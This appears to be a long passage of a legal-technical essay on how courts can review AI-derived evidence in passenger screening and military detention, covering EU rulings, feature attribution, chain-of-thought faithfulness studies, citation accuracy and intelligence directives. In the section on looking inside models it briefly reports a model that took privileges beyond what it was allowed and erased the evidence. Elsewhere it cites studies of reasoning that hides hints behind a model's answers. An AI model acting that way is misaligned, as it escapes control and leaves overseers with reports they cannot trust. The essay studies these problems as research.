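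The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Before a flight, states may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, and may not search whatever their intelligence agencies hold. The court also read the word "pre-determined" as ruling out machine learning that can change the assessment process, its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

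The judges' broader reason was that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. An official could not then meaningfully review the match. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective remedy under article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, since it would be hard to show a court that the match was discriminatory.

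Fixed criteria are lawful only with several safeguards:

- An official must individually review every match without automated means, following clear and objective criteria.
- The passenger unit may not pass on a match if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to think that the result is discriminatory.
- Other authorities may not take a seriously harmful decision because of the automated result alone. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority.
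- The unit must document all the processing, including the human review.
- The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, but need not see them at that stage.
- A court hearing the challenge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where there is a threat to state security.

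The last safeguard gives the judge much more than the Wisconsin court required in *Loomis*, where the weights behind the score remained secret. The exception for state security limits what the passenger can see, but *GM* suggests that the passenger should still learn the substance of the grounds.

### Fixed models that nobody can explain

People choose fixed criteria and can therefore check them for discrimination before use and revise them if they produce too many false positives. The court requires these checks and revisions, and requires the criteria to take account of facts in the passenger's favour. If a passenger later sues, the judge can examine the criteria that produced the match. A program that rewrites its own criteria could drop one that officials had approved and add another that nobody had checked.

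A model that never changes can still be opaque. If the NSA had trained SKYNET's random forest once and left it unchanged, its scores would have been just as hard to explain. A simple points table could adjust its weights every week and log each change, so that anyone could work out why it flagged a passenger. It would still break the ban on self-learning screening if nobody reviewed the changes.

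| | Someone can explain a match | Nobody can explain a match |
|---|---|---|
| **People set or approve the criteria** | Lawful, with the safeguards | Apparently allowed by the word "pre-determined", but open to the court's objection about remedies |
| **The program changes its criteria without review** | Forbidden, even if a log would explain the match | Forbidden |

The ban therefore does not match the problem of opacity. A state could also retrain an opaque model every month and have an official approve each version. The judgment does not specify how well the official would have to understand the model.

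The other safeguards partly fill this gap. A passenger cannot understand how the criteria work if the state's own engineers don't, and an official cannot easily check whether an opaque model gives weight to facts in the passenger's favour. If a state gave the court the whole model, including every weight, the judge could "examine" it in the literal sense, but this would not serve the purpose of the examination. The court's reasoning about remedies should therefore apply to a fixed opaque model too, although the judgment does not expressly forbid one. Another 2023 article on Verfassungsblog emphasises that reasoning and presents the ruling as a warning about artificial intelligence as well as self-learning risk models.

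### Later rulings and scholarship

Another ruling, from November 2023, is named after the same Belgian group. Schröder's *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority* distinguishes it from the passenger case. The November ruling concerned people who ask a data protection authority to check how police or similar bodies have used their data. The authority may sometimes reply only that it has made the necessary checks. Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules* reports that a court must then be able to see the authority's reasons, evidence and conclusions, and decide whether so brief an answer was justified. The person may still learn very little, even after a court has reviewed the material.

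Academic lawyers have generally focused on the reasons given for decisions. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that public authorities can use AI lawfully if legislation defines in some detail what the system may do and the authorities explain which information and data were used in each decision. They regard such explanations as a precondition for any human review. However, a list of inputs would not explain how an opaque model reached its conclusion.

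In *Judicial Oversight in the Age of AI*, Shaharyar (2026) is more pessimistic about both officials and judges. Border officials have little incentive to overrule the software, because admitting a terrorist may ruin their careers, while turning away an innocent tourist carries almost no risk for them. EU judges reviewing complex technical assessments traditionally look for obvious errors, and mistakes in a model's weights are seldom obvious. Shaharyar would make the authority prove its system is sound. This seems fairer than expecting a traveller to find the fault, though a judge would still have to decide what counts as proof.

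### Armed forces abroad

Some of these rulings can affect soldiers abroad. As *A. and Others* notes, the European Convention on Human Rights obliges each member state to secure rights "within its jurisdiction". The human rights court has since held that this jurisdiction can cover people a state's soldiers detain in another country. Britain's Supreme Court found in 2017 that British forces in Afghanistan had not given a detainee, Serdar Mohammed, an effective way to challenge his detention.

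The human rights court treats internment in wars between states differently. In *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014), which concerned an Iraqi whom British troops captured in 2003, it interpreted the Convention together with the Geneva Conventions. It accepted that review by an independent court might be impracticable in such a war. Another competent body could review internment if it was impartial and its procedure was fair enough to prevent arbitrary detention. The court did not settle how specific the allegations must be. An internee's lawyer could argue that no procedure is fair if the internee cannot answer the case, and could cite *A. and Others*, which applied that principle during a public emergency. The army could answer that SIAC sat in London, with security-cleared barristers available and no fighting nearby.

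The United States and Israel are not parties to the Convention, so these rulings do not bind Israel's military judges or the American courts and commissions. The two EU judgments interpret laws on asylum and airline data and bind member states when they apply EU law. An EU country's army is not ordinarily applying EU law when it interns people abroad. Its reviewers could adopt the rule from *GM* that they must see the facts behind a security agency's opinion, but the judgment does not require it.

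## What technical explanations of a model can show a judge

The EU court objected to opaque screening partly because an official or a judge might be unable to find out why the software had picked somebody. If a judge asked why a man had a high score, an army could offer several kinds of technical explanation. Some are exact but cover only the model's arithmetic, while others read like a court's reasons but may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. All of them take the model's inputs as given, so they cannot show whether those inputs were true.

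### A scoring rule that anyone can read

Suppose software scores the residents of an occupied town on two facts: whether a person's phone has been in contact with a watched number, and whether it has been at a site where fighters meet. Everyone starts at 0.05. Contact adds 0.30, presence at the site adds 0.10, and having both adds a further 0.20. The software flags anyone who reaches 0.40. A man whose phone meets both conditions scores 0.65.

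A judge who has this rule can recompute the score without an engineer. If the man proves that his phone was never at the site, his score falls to 0.35 and the flag disappears. The judge can also question the rule itself, such as why the combination adds an extra 0.20, but the rule does not contain the answer. A points table that an officer made up is just as readable as one based on ten thousand cases, so the judge still needs test results. The judge also needs some assurance that the army ran the rule it disclosed.

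In *Algorithmic fog of war*, a study of AI in weapons, the legal scholars Kwik and Van Engers (2021) write that the designers of a rule-based program know why it reached its conclusion because they chose its rules. But models quickly become hard to understand as they grow more complex. The scholars point out that nobody can visualise a model with 17 variables, and that a system made of several models can be opaque even if people understand each one. An army that merged a voice match, a phone score and a watchlist entry into one rating might be able to document all three and still not explain the rating.

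### Dividing a score among its inputs

When a model is too complicated to read, engineers can use feature attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. A well-known method called SHAP relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

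Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is how much the score rises when *i* joins the group. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average rise over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Now suppose that the town's rule is hidden inside an opaque model, which an engineer can run but not read. The model returns 0.05 with neither fact, 0.35 with the contact alone, 0.15 with the site alone and 0.65 with both. Two inputs can arrive in only two orders:

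| Order | Rise from the contact | Rise from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Contact first, then site | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 |
| Site first, then contact | 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **0.40** | **0.20** |

The two attributions and the baseline of 0.05 add up to the man's score of 0.65.

A judge could easily misread these numbers. If the man disproves the visit to the site, the model would give him 0.35, which is below the threshold. A judge who simply subtracted the visit's 0.20 from his original score would get 0.45, which is above it. The results differ because the formula splits the bonus for having both facts equally between them, but the man loses the whole bonus when either fact is removed. An attribution measures a fact's average contribution, so a judge who wants to know the score without that fact has to ask for the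 model to be run again.

The numbers also depend on whom the engineers compare the man with. The baseline above is a resident with neither fact. If they had compared him with people who live beside the site, who all have the second fact, the baseline would be 0.15. The entire rise of 0.50 would then be attributed to the contact and none of it to the site. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution means little to a judge who doesn't know the comparison group. With 80 inputs, as in the SKYNET experiment, there are also about a million billion billion groups of inputs to try, so software has to estimate the averages from a sample.

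Attribution is most useful for catching a model that relies on something irrelevant. *Black Box paradox*, Miklai's short commentary on military AI, describes Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classification. The highlighting could reveal that the program that recognised horses was relying on a copyright tag. An attribution for the sergeant's voice match might likewise show that the program was responding to the handset.

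### Whose number was it?

Suppose the number is on the watchlist because an informant said it belonged to a bomb-maker. If the informant lied, or the bomb-maker had sold the phone a month before the call, the model would receive the same input, return the same 0.65, and attribute the same 0.40 to the contact. The attribution shows that the contact affected the score. To find out whether the number belonged to the man the informant named, the judge needs the informant's report, its date, and some evidence of who was using the phone at the time of the call.

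The army might show the detainee the attribution but redact the contact's identity. He would learn that contact with an unnamed number contributed 0.40 to the score and presence at a named site 0.20. Unlike a bare score, this would let him dispute the visit to the site, and in this example winning that point alone would remove the flag. He would also know that the phone contact counted most against him, but he could not point out that the number is his dentist's. If the redacted version kept the date of the call, he might remember that his brother had the phone that day.

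The judge may see the name and can then test the informant's story, but knows nothing about the dentist or the brother. The attribution shows the judge roughly how much is secret. The army has withheld the identity behind two-thirds of the rise in the man's score, which would be a good reason to press for a fuller gist. In *A. and Others*, the two men who knew about the money but not its alleged link to terrorism faced a similar gap in the case against them.

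### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output. For example, without the contact, the man's score would have been 0.15, below the 0.40 threshold. This is often more useful to a detainee than an attribution because it identifies a fact worth disproving. But there can be several true counterfactuals. Removing either the contact or the visit brings the score below the threshold, so if the army mentioned only the contact, the man would not know that disproving the visit would also lift the flag. A detainee's lawyer should ask for every fact whose removal alone would lift the flag.

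Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running it again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for language models. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour, edits the request and counts how often the behaviour persists. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two settings, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Such an investigation costs a dollar or two.

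A military judge could order the same test on an intelligence summary. In the wedding case, the operator could replace "equipment" with "chairs" and see whether the program still described the man as a logistics facilitator. The test works on an opaque model, and the army can run it without showing the file to anyone outside the court. But the army must have kept the exact version of the model and everything the analyst typed into it.

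Asking a language model for its own counterfactual is much less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as guessing from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. They ran the models on every combination of facts, so they knew exactly where each prediction changed. Then they asked each model to change a case so that its own prediction would flip.

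The models' alterations nearly always worked, but they were usually far bigger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Newer models may do better, but rerunning a model takes so little effort that a court does not need to accept its explanation untested.

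### Reasons that a language model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can closely resemble the reasons a court expects, so researchers have tested whether it is faithful, meaning whether it mentions what influenced the answer. They often do this by planting a hint. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

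In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions they gave to their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a judge should not take a long explanation as a sign of candour.

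Young extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model graded the reasoning in these cases, and by its grading 69.7 per cent acknowledged the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

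These percentages depend heavily on the method. With a different automatic grader, the overall figure for the same cases was 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 75 per cent, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A supplier that told a court its model was "90 per cent faithful" would have to explain how it had measured this.

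The differences between hints are more informative for a military judge. Models acknowledged a hint most often, 79.4 per cent of the time, when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate was 53.9 per cent when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was the model's own supposed answer from an earlier conversation. The last two hints resemble situations in ordinary intelligence work. An analyst may tell the program what the section already believes about a man, or the file may contain the program's previous report on him. The program could then repeat the old conclusion and supply new reasons for it, much as the analysts in *Parhat* seem to have copied one another.

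It also matters which text the court receives, because many systems keep the working separate from the answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed the hint and searched both the working and the answer for words connected with it. Such words appeared only in the working in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Keyword searches are crude, since a word like "source" can appear for other reasons and a paraphrase would be missed. Still, the gap is large enough that a judge who gets only the finished paragraph should ask for the working and for the analyst's request.

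A reader who sees all of a model's reasoning may still be unable to tell which steps the answer depended on. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied this on mathematics problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it finish from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, the model checked for an error twice, in almost the same words. The first check made no difference. The second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, because it uncovered a wrong sign.

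Language models that read the text could not reliably pick out the steps that mattered. Training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. The experiment used small models and mathematics, and did not test human readers. Still, it suggests that a judge or lawyer who finds one paragraph of a model's reasoning persuasive should be somewhat cautious about assuming that the conclusion rests on it.

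There is evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Eighteen models judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted the verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the remaining error the explanation removed:

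$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 85 per cent, it removes a quarter of the mistakes. The explanations tested removed between 11 and 37 per cent of mistakes, depending on the model, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it decided. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

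These results are consistent with the hint experiments. An explanation can be informative on average and badly wrong about one person, which is a problem when a judge is deciding on that person's detention. Questioning the model afterwards may not help either. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models their own answers to a moral question in which the user had first stated an opinion, and asked whether they would have answered differently without that opinion. The correct response was yes in half the cases, but the smaller model almost always said yes and the larger one almost always said no. After training on thousands of reruns, the smaller model recognised 82 per cent of the cases in which the opinion had mattered, with false alarms in 9 per cent of the others. The larger model improved to recognising only 11 per cent of the cases in which it had mattered.

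### Citations to source documents

A summary with citations lets a judge read the evidence directly instead of relying on the model's reasoning, as long as the judge can open the cited documents. Otherwise, the citations may only make the summary look better supported than it is.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. Software matched each link to the sentences it was supposed to support, and a language model compared those sentences with the linked page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the stated facts only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

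The other statements weren't necessarily false, because the grader also failed a statement when the page didn't mention the fact or the match was uncertain. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, which may have been too strict a reading of the model's citations. Other tests have produced better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 per cent, though the paper itself finds that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses that models cite are fabricated.

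An intelligence agency could easily catch fabricated references, because a program can check whether a report with the cited number exists. It is harder to catch a reference to a real report about the right man that does not contain the alleged fact. A judge who can see only that the reference is genuine and relevant would miss this error.

Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations became less accurate as the models did more research. The models made between 2 and 150 searches and page visits. At the low end, the cited sources supported about 80 per cent of the statements from both models. At the high end, they supported 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, although the links remained just as valid and relevant. Nobody has publicly tested whether the same thing happens with classified archives. If it does, a summary drawn from hundreds of intercepts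 would need more checking than one drawn from five, though it would probably get less.

A judge who checks every citation can still miss two problems. A cited source, such as an informant's report, can support a statement and still be wrong. Citations also lead only to the material used in the summary. If the program left out a transcript it had processed, in which the cousin asks how many guests are coming, the judge could verify every reference without learning that the transcript existed.

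### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also tried examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works, instead of relying on what it writes. One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One describes activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

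*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses such tools to audit models before release. An early version of one model gained computer privileges it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

The tool can also reveal information that is in a model but not in its output. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, essays by native speakers of nine languages. The model identified the writers' native languages more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves. This could matter in a discrimination claim, because a program might detect a man's ethnic group from his messages without mentioning it. But his lawyer would still have to prove that the program used the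 information against him, and the tools are poor at establishing causes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving an AI agent a conversation with a model and a proposed change to the request, then asking it to estimate the chance that the change would alter the model's behaviour. Sometimes the agent could also use one of three tools for reading activations. On Gemma, the agent's AUC (the measure used earlier for bail tools, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. None of the tools helped on a second model either. With Google's Gemini as the agent, the autoencoder's descriptions reduced the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic and had helped to create the autoencoder, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

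The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the researchers changed and the behaviour that followed, but they stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change affected the behaviour. Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once filled in the name of a video streamer that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the descriptions referred to listing famous streamers. The agent relied on those descriptions and got the answer wrong.

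Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from more parts of the model and rewarding it for accurate statements late in training. The new version did better on most of their tests, but not on the one closest to a judge's question. In that test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with a mark beside the right answer and then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. The autoencoder's description was supposed to reveal whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Perhaps the new version did no better because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

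The descriptions can also be false. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the tool's developers found that it makes untrue statements about the text the model has read, and that further training does not reduce them. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these errors by rewarding accuracy, but when they did so throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

These experiments mostly used small models, and earlier studies had more success finding secrets that researchers had trained into a model. Such tools can give an engineer a lead, but a judge should not accept one of their descriptions as the reason for a man's score unless someone has confirmed it by changing the input.

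### Explanation or measured accuracy

The law on weapons has produced the fullest argument against a court asking only how often a model is right, though that might be the better course if explanations are this limited. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that no treaty expressly forbids opaque AI, but they argue that using a fully opaque system could violate the law of armed conflict, because that law assumes people can foresee what their weapons will do.

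Before adopting an AI weapon, a state has to make sure that it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and good test results may not carry over to a battlefield that differs from the training data. Before an attack, a commander has to estimate the harm to civilians, which requires some idea of how the system will react to that place and enemy. After an unlawful attack, the state has to find the cause, prevent a repetition and punish anyone responsible, but an operator who did not know how the system worked could say that the result was unforeseeable.

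Kwik and Van Engers do not expect a commander to study a model under fire, so they want developers to build in explanations beforehand. Their conclusion also covers fewer systems than it may seem to, because they accept that opacity comes in degrees and that some black boxes allow a loose ranking of their variables. A model with usable feature attributions would arguably not be fully opaque.

The article is about physical weapons and excludes purely digital systems that support decisions, so it applies to detention only by analogy. Its argument about foreseeing an attack transfers badly, but its argument about finding and correcting errors transfers well because a review board has to decide every few months whether the original decision still stands. The board also has time to examine an explanation, unlike a commander under fire.

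The case for putting accuracy first is that mistakes hurt people. If an opaque model wrongly flags fewer civilians than a readable rule, insisting on the rule means detaining more harmless people for the sake of a better explanation. Kwik and Van Engers admit that giving up performance can look counterintuitive if better performance would save lives, and they leave the right balance open. They also note that the law does not require a perfect weapon and that lawyers may judge reliability on overall performance. Feigenson and Carney reason similarly when they are willing to accept good independent tests in place of an explanation in court.

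Military policy may be moving the same way. Miklai reports that NATO and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to stress explainability, but that more recent strategy documents, which Miklai does not identify, prioritize performance, sound data and audits of the development process. Miklai considers the change a mistake and proposes that systems give operators general explanations in terms of probability, which would reveal less to an enemy than full transparency.

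The selective labels problem makes accuracy especially hard to measure in detention cases, which considerably weakens the accuracy-first position for them. A judge also cannot tell from an accuracy figure for the whole population that one man's file contains his brother's phone call.

Suppose the army had good figures showing that, among 1,000 people, an opaque model made 60 mistakes and a readable rule made 100. If half of the rule's mistakes came from wrong facts that detainees could correct once they saw them, the rule would end up with 50 mistakes and be the better choice. If detainees could correct only 20, it would end up with 80 and be the worse choice. Which is better depends on how many mistakes come from wrong facts and how many from weak prediction, and there is no public data on this for any military system.

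The comparison also assumes that nobody can correct the opaque model's inputs. If the army disclosed them, a detainee could point out the wrong ones and the operator could run the model again, even if no one could explain how it worked. If half of its 60 mistakes also came from wrong facts, correcting those facts would leave 30 mistakes, fewer than the readable rule makes in either case. With several hundred inputs, the detainee would need an attribution or a series of reruns to know which were worth disputing.

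## Proposals for disclosure when the intelligence must stay secret

A detainee can correct a wrong input only if he sees it, and the army may have good reason to keep it secret. Gists and special advocates are the best-known responses to this problem. The other proposals mostly give the judge more information, and agencies or courts already use some of them for evidence produced by people.

| Measure | Who would see what | What it would repair | Main cost | Has anyone tried it? |
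|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | The judge sees where each statement came from | Source secrecy, and details lost in record-keeping | Low if software keeps the log, high if analysts must rebuild it | Partly, in American intelligence reports |
| Validation report | The judge, and perhaps the defence, sees error rates | Some of the harm from model opacity | Months of testing | American policy required tests, but apparently not for judges |
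| Layered explanation | The judge sees a plain summary and can ask for technical detail | Misreading of scores | Analysts' time | Researchers proposed it for British officials |
| Cleared technical expert | The expert sees the model and the file | Source secrecy, and opacity as far as an explanation exists | One more person knows the secrets | Yes, in surveillance oversight |
| Corroboration rule | Nobody sees anything new | Neither, but it limits the harm from both | The army may have to free someone dangerous | Yes, for confessions |
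| Published policies and totals | The public sees rules and numbers | Neither in a particular case | Low | Partly |
| Cryptographic proof | Anyone can check which model produced a score | Doubt about whether the army switched models | Computing time | Only in research |

### Source notes and AI labels

American intelligence analysts already have to cite their sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires a numbered note wherever a judgment depends on a source, with the originator, the date and an identifier for finding the document. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its motives or the age of its information. They should cite the most original usable source, and the directive encourages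 them to state which sources really corroborate each other. The four documents in *Parhat* would have failed this standard, but the directive's first version dates from October 2007, after the tribunal had decided Parhat's case.

A companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203), requires analysts to separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments and to consider other explanations. It also defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. In the wedding case, the analyst would have had to present "logistics facilitator" as a judgment and consider whether the caller was planning a party. The score of 0.87 would count as "very likely" only if it was a probability and not just a ranking.

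The source notes these rules require may be missing from the judge's file. Directive 206 covers only the types of report that agencies and ODNI designate, so it might not cover a paragraph that a brigade writes for a review board. Agencies may also alter or remove the notes in copies with a lower classification. However, one kind of document identifier is unclassified and can stay when the rest of the note is removed. A judge who saw the same identifier cited for three statements would know that they came from one document, though different documents can depend on a single informant.

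In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without its notes, but must reissue it with them within 30 days. A detainee's first review might take place before the notes are available, but they should be available by a six-monthly review. Agencies generally have to keep records of fleeting sources, such as chat transcripts, for only a year. An analyst's exchange with a language model seems to be such a source, so the agency could delete the record while the detainee was still interned.

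A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies must also keep data traceable from a program's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable, and register every model. Together these duties come close to requiring a provenance record. But an agency can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods, and the directive makes no exception for a judge with clearance.

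Directive 505 may even increase source secrecy. If a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data. A summary of public Facebook posts could be classified top secret because the model had also been exposed to top-secret intercepts. Staff may apply a lower marking if existing classification guidance supports it, and a judge would have good reason to ask whether they considered this.

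The future of Directive 505 is uncertain. ODNI wrote it partly to carry out a 2024 presidential memorandum and its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which required a warning on intelligence reports based solely on AI output. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". It is unclear whether that phrase covers the directive, which also rests on older statutes. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) had reported in March that ODNI was drafting a new policy framework.

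The strongest labelling proposal appeared in a U.S. Senate bill pending in May 2026. The label would name the AI system, describe the task it performed and give a contact for questions. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later used the material on an intelligence agency's computers. But the bill covers only intelligence that could help with lethal targeting. Some detention files would contain such material, though the label might still disappear when somebody retyped a paragraph for the judge. A separate clause would have the agencies study whether to track AI-generated intelligence more generally.

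Neither the 2024 framework nor the 2026 memorandum gives anyone a right to enforce it in court, but a judge can still consider an agency's own standards when weighing its evidence. The presumption of regularity in *Latif* is that officials followed their usual procedure. If Directive 206 required notes and the report has none, the judge has a specific reason to doubt that they did.

### Error rates for people like the detainee

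A provenance record can show that a score contributed to a conclusion, but the judge also needs a validation report to assess whether the score was reliable. This report describes how the program performed on people whose true status the testers knew. It should give the date of the tests, the threshold score for flagging someone, the share of real threats the program caught and the share of harmless people it flagged. These figures need to come from tests on people who resemble the detainee.

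Suppose a program wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless men in a province, but 15 per cent of the harmless lorry drivers, because they call many strangers and stop in many towns. A judge who reviews a driver's detention and sees only the provincial average will underestimate the error rate for drivers by a factor of more than seven.

Narrow groups also leave few people to test. If the testers tried 60 harmless drivers and the program flagged none, it could still wrongly flag about 5 per cent of such drivers, because a program with that error rate would clear all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The report should therefore give the number tested as well as the percentage. It should also explain how the testers knew that these people were harmless.

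The White House framework came close to requiring such reports. It presumed that AI was "high-impact" if it strongly influenced whether officials classified somebody as a suspected terrorist in a decision affecting that person's liberty. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions and check whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. Where practicable, somebody outside the development team also had to evaluate them. The results went to officials inside the agency, and the framework did not mention judges.

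The 2026 memorandum that replaced it also calls for rigorous testing. It required defence and intelligence chiefs to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October, and to publish them "where appropriate". Standard methods would help a judge compare two programs, but the judge would still need the test results for the program whose conclusion is in the file.

### Explanations in layers

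A judge may find a long validation report as hard to use as a bare score. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to present "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior officials. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from a research centre in the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for AI. The researchers spent seven months in 2023 and 2024 gathering evidence across assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments (Tsolova, 2024, *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI*).

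The Alan Turing Institute's study recommends presenting the material in layers. The main report should be clear to readers with no technical training, and more detail on the system's performance and limits should be available on request. Digital Watch's *The Alan Turing Institute stresses AI's vital role in UK national security* quotes the study's finding that decision-makers' technical knowledge "varied greatly". Participants repeatedly said that officials would need a basic understanding of AI before basing an important decision on it. The study also recommends that the head of Britain's intelligence assessment profession write guidance on how to communicate uncertainty in such reports.

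In a detention file, the first layer could be a paragraph stating what the program concluded and how often such conclusions are right. The second could contain the provenance record and validation results, and the third the model itself, for an expert. This would save time, but whoever writes the first layer strongly influences whether the judge asks for the rest. Unlike a minister, who can call for another briefing when in doubt, a military judge in an ex parte hearing may have only the prosecutor to ask, so the first layer should at least mention the main weakness that the later ones reveal.

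### Technical experts with clearance

Somebody has to be able to read the third layer. A security-cleared expert could rerun the model without a disputed fact, check that the army had used the version it tested, or notice that two findings came from the same record. The expert would then tell the judge or the special advocate what the results meant for the case.

Similar arrangements exist for overseeing surveillance. A 2015 American statute lets the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a civilian court that sits in secret, appoint outside advisers with expertise in communications technology. Britain's surveillance watchdog has a Technology Advisory Panel. These arrangements show that a state can trust outsiders with technical secrets. But because both deal largely with whether a method is lawful, they offer little evidence of how well an expert could assess one person's score.

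Finding specialists could be difficult because few have clearance, and many who have it work for the agencies or their suppliers. The White House memorandum orders officials to start building a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to help with national security problems. Military judges could draw on such a reserve if the rules allowed it, though the memorandum doesn't mention courts.

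An expert who works for the special advocate has a clear reason to look for faults. One who advises the judge may be more neutral, but if nobody in the closed hearing can question the advice, the judge could defer to the expert instead of the model. Where a country has special advocates, the expert would probably be more useful working for them. An internment board that has no special advocate needs its own expert.

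### Requiring independent corroboration

Another option is to forbid detention on an algorithmic conclusion unless independent evidence supports it. American courts-martial already treat confessions similarly under Military Rule of Evidence 304, which lets a court use a confession to decide guilt only if independent evidence tends to show that it is trustworthy. The EU court's safeguards for passenger screening and Wisconsin's limits on COMPAS scores also stop officials from relying on the software alone.

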